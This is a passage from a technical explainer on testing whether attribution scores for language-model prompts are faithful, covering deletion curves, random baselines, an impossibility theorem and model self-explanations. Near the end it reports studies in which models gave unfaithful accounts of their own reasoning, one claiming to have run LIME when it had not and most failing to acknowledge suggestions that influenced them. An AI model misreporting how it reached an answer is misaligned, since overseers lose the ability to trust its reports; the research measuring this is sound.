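| 3 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Area under the curve | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Each step covers a fifth of the prompt, so the area is 0.2 times the sum of the steps' average heights. For the first curve, the averages are 0.405, 0.005 and three zeros, which gives $0.2 \times 0.41 = 0.082$. A low area is good for deletion and a high area is good for insertion. The last two columns have the same area because they contain the same altered prompts in reverse order.

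For long prompts, Liang and colleagues mask the words in 20 steps. They rescale the scores so that the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0. The area under the resulting curve depends only on the order in which the words are masked, so they also use a second measure that compares the remaining score with the remaining share of positive credit. If "France" has 90% of the credit, masking it should remove about 90% of the score.

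Areas under the curve can be compared only between rankings of the same prompt and answer. If a prompt repeats itself, as "In France, the French capital is" does, even the best ranking produces a curve that falls late, so no single area counts as good for every prompt. Random rankings provide a useful minimum standard.

### Scores that don't add up can still rank words well

Nguyen compared Integrated Gradients with random rankings on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model on which the method's scores often don't sum to the total they should. All earlier tokens could receive credit. For each answer token, the test changed 12 positions in ranked order and compared the resulting area under the curve with the areas from five random orders. The attribution ranking did better than random on 91% of answer tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion.

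The completeness residual was only weakly related to this success. Its rank correlation with the ranking's advantage over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, whereas a residual that reliably identified poor rankings would have had a correlation close to −1. Discarding every attribution with a large residual would therefore have eliminated many useful rankings.

A small residual also does not show that the ranking is good. A method that attributed the entire change in log-probability to "The" would satisfy completeness perfectly but fail the deletion test.

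Beating random orders is still a low standard. Some of the wins could come from removing the start-of-text token, which received much of the attribution on this model, rather than from finding the meaningful words.

### When the damage itself changes the answer

Removing almost any words from a prompt makes the original answer less likely, so a large drop in its probability does not show that a method chose the right words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. It keeps the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, removes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains.

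In one of their examples, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With an empty text, the score is 0.50. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, it is 0.72, so the two words preserve

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

of the prediction. They beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. When the researchers replaced the other words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the share fell to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

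They ran such tests on seven language models, using attention and gradients to explain the models' predictions on four classification tasks. With deletion, the explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Some of the 18 had win rates above 49%, close to chance, but others were far lower, down to 29.5% for gradients on GPT-2.

The choice between deleting and replacing words could reverse a result. Attention's win rate on one task with a Llama 3.2 model was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. With a Qwen model on the same task, it was about 77% either way, which is much stronger evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but replacement gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews.

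*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also summarises several attempts to make the model cope better with damaged inputs. ROAR retrains the model after removing features, to separate their importance from the effect of unfamiliar input. ROAD fills the gaps with plausible content, partly because the shape of a gap can reveal the answer. In text, for example, three masks in a row suggest a long name. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a changed model, while someone auditing a product needs to know about the model in use.

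Other tests keep each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods whose scores are high overall. Suppose one method gives the five France tokens scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those scores. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 2.2 tokens on average and the second 1.44, so the first preserves more of the prediction.

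Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of tokens. In this example, squaring the first set of scores makes the two methods identical. With the correction, no method they tested was consistently best at finding words that are enough to preserve the prediction.

### Finding evidence that is already known

Evidence recovery tests an attribution without altering the prompt. Researchers use a task where they know which words contain the answer and check whether those words rank highly. They might hide the sentence "The code for Lisbon is 48213" in a long text and ask for the code. The code is invented, so the model can't have learned it in training and must have used that sentence. The score is the share of the words known to contain the answer that rank in, say, the top 10% of the text.

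This test counts only the marked words. The model also needs "code" and "Lisbon" in the question to determine which number to report, but ranking them highly doesn't raise an attribution's score and can lower it by pushing marked words out of the top 10%.

The test is less reliable when the answer is a real fact, because the model may have learned it in training. If the model answered without using the marked sentence, an attribution that correctly gives that sentence a low score would fail the test.

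Recovery and deletion tests can disagree. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP recovered the supporting facts more often than FlashTrace, but Liang and colleagues found that AttnLRP did much worse on deletion (0.155 against 0.033, where lower is better). One test ranked sentences and the other ranked tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

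Agreement with the words that people consider relevant is an even weaker test. Basu and Chakraborty used a dataset in which people had highlighted the words that justify each label. Across about 400 examples for each of three models, the overlap between these words and the explanation barely correlated with the explanation's win rate against random sets (less than 0.04 in either direction). The sample was too small to rule out a weak link, but explanations that looked sensible were not much more likely to be faithful.

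### The impossibility theorem

These tests examine particular attributions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can safely conclude from the scores alone, such as whether the model's output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

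The theorem also assumes that the features vary continuously and that the reference input lies outside the small region the user is asking about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that region with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

An example with one feature shows why the scores can mislead. Let the reference be $x = 0$ and the real input $x = 1$, and compare two models:

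$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the real input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 in each. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is $1$ and the slope of $g$ is $-1$. A small increase in the feature therefore raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$, even though the feature has the same score in both. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the real input and changes it elsewhere to give the feature any desired score.

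Two numbers describe how well a user can tell two behaviours apart. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each measured on the model where the user does worst. For any way of reading the scores, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule for interpreting complete and linear scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

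A guarantee has to hold for every possible model, so an attribution method without one might still work on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks, none of them language models, on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

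An analyst can avoid the theorem's limits in several ways. Scores can be informative if the analyst knows that the model is simple, for instance linear. Gradients correctly describe the effect of small enough changes. The analyst can also run the model on the altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will show whether the output depends on a feature, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In one case with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect with more than 90% probability and never report a false one. Finding out what the model outputs for the France prompt without "France" takes only one run.

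Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond complete and linear methods. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. They prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small. Gradients can still predict the effects of tiny changes, because the result concerns inputs further away. The proofs cover tabular data, so they don't establish whether gradients are informative for prompts, but swapping "France" for "Italy" is also a larger change than those gradients are known to predict well.

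### Does the theorem apply to mixture-of-experts models?

Nguyen argues that the theorem does not apply to Integrated Gradients when the model is a mixture of experts. The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete, and jumps between experts make Integrated Gradients incomplete.

That is correct, but it is no reason to trust the scores. A method that the theorem doesn't cover may still do no better than guessing. The jumps also add an error that the scores for an ordinary network don't have.

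The exception may also be smaller than it looks. Specificity and sensitivity are measured in the worst case, so adding models to the set of possibilities can't improve them. A mixture-of-experts network whose experts are all identical has no jumps, and Integrated Gradients is complete on it. If such networks can represent the functions used in the proof, the limit holds for any set that contains them, including sets that also contain networks whose experts differ. An analyst could avoid the limit only by knowing that the model belongs to a narrower set in which the scores are informative, and a large residual doesn't establish that.

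Freezing the routing makes the scores add up better, which brings the method back toward the theorem's conditions. The deletion and insertion results on OLMoE are better evidence of whether its rankings are right than the unmet assumption is.

### Asking the model which words mattered

Asking the model for the scores would take much less computation. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, using a task where a model decides whether two records, such as those for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B gave their decision along with a score for each field or word. The researchers then removed fields or words, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the model's accuracy fell across ten datasets.

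| Source of the scores | Area for fields | Area for words |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | 0.15–0.32 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Methods that alter the records and observe the model | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

Lower is better, so the models' own scores were clearly worse. They also depended on how the researchers asked. For Claude and Llama, rankings from different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5. The comparison somewhat favours the other methods, because they also work by altering features, but this seems unlikely to explain why the rankings changed from one prompt to another.

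The researchers also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run a formal attribution method. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a formal method that fits a linear model to the effects of many altered inputs, but some of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama described a different procedure from one record to the next.

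A model's account can still be a useful starting point. The researchers built a hybrid method, Ellmer, that collects the features a model names under three different prompts, then tests only those features by altering the records. It was nearly as faithful as the full search and used far fewer tokens.

Newer models have the same difficulty with a simpler question. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) asked eleven frontier models whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in four attempts without it. Nine models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The average of each model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy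 on the others was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on statements corrected to match the results of such removal tests, which raised the models' accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training on shuffled labels left a model at chance, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. One trained model still made mistakes in about one in six responses, and training only on user suggestions worsened its reports about other kinds of information.

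A model's explanation of its answer can also depend on different prompt words than the answer does. Admoni and colleagues ranked the prompt words by importance, once for a model's answer and once for its explanation. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients, and it was about the same for right and wrong answers. A low correlation does not prove that an explanation is false, because the words that influence an explanation need not be the words it mentions. Admoni and colleagues also trained models to bring the two rankings closer together, but the improvement measured with one attribution method did not appear with the other.

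### What to report

Anyone who publishes prompt scores should state:

- the five choices in the attribution contract, with the unit of the score
- the model version, the full prompt (including any system prompt and template) and the exact answer
- the attribution method and its settings, including the substitute or reference input
- the completeness residual, if the scores are supposed to add up
- a test that follows the contract, compared with random rankings and repeated with a second substitute

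The following mistakes are common, and each has a sign that a reader can look for:

| Misreading | Sign |
|---|---|
| The prompt hardly mattered, because the model's own words got most of the credit | Generated tokens were eligible for credit |
| A word with a low score is irrelevant | The prompt repeats the information, or the reply had already stated it |
| One method gives "France" more weight than another | The two sets of scores use different units or scaling |
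| The scores are accurate because they add up | There is a residual but no deletion or insertion test |
| The top words matter because removing them changes the answer | There is no comparison with random words |
| The explanation is faithful because it looks sensible | The only evidence is agreement with people's expectations |
| A different word in place of "France" would have changed the answer | Nobody ran the model with that word |
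| The scores show how the model reasoned | The text describes steps, but only prompt words have scores |
| The model knows which words it used | The scores come from asking it, and change when the question is reworded |
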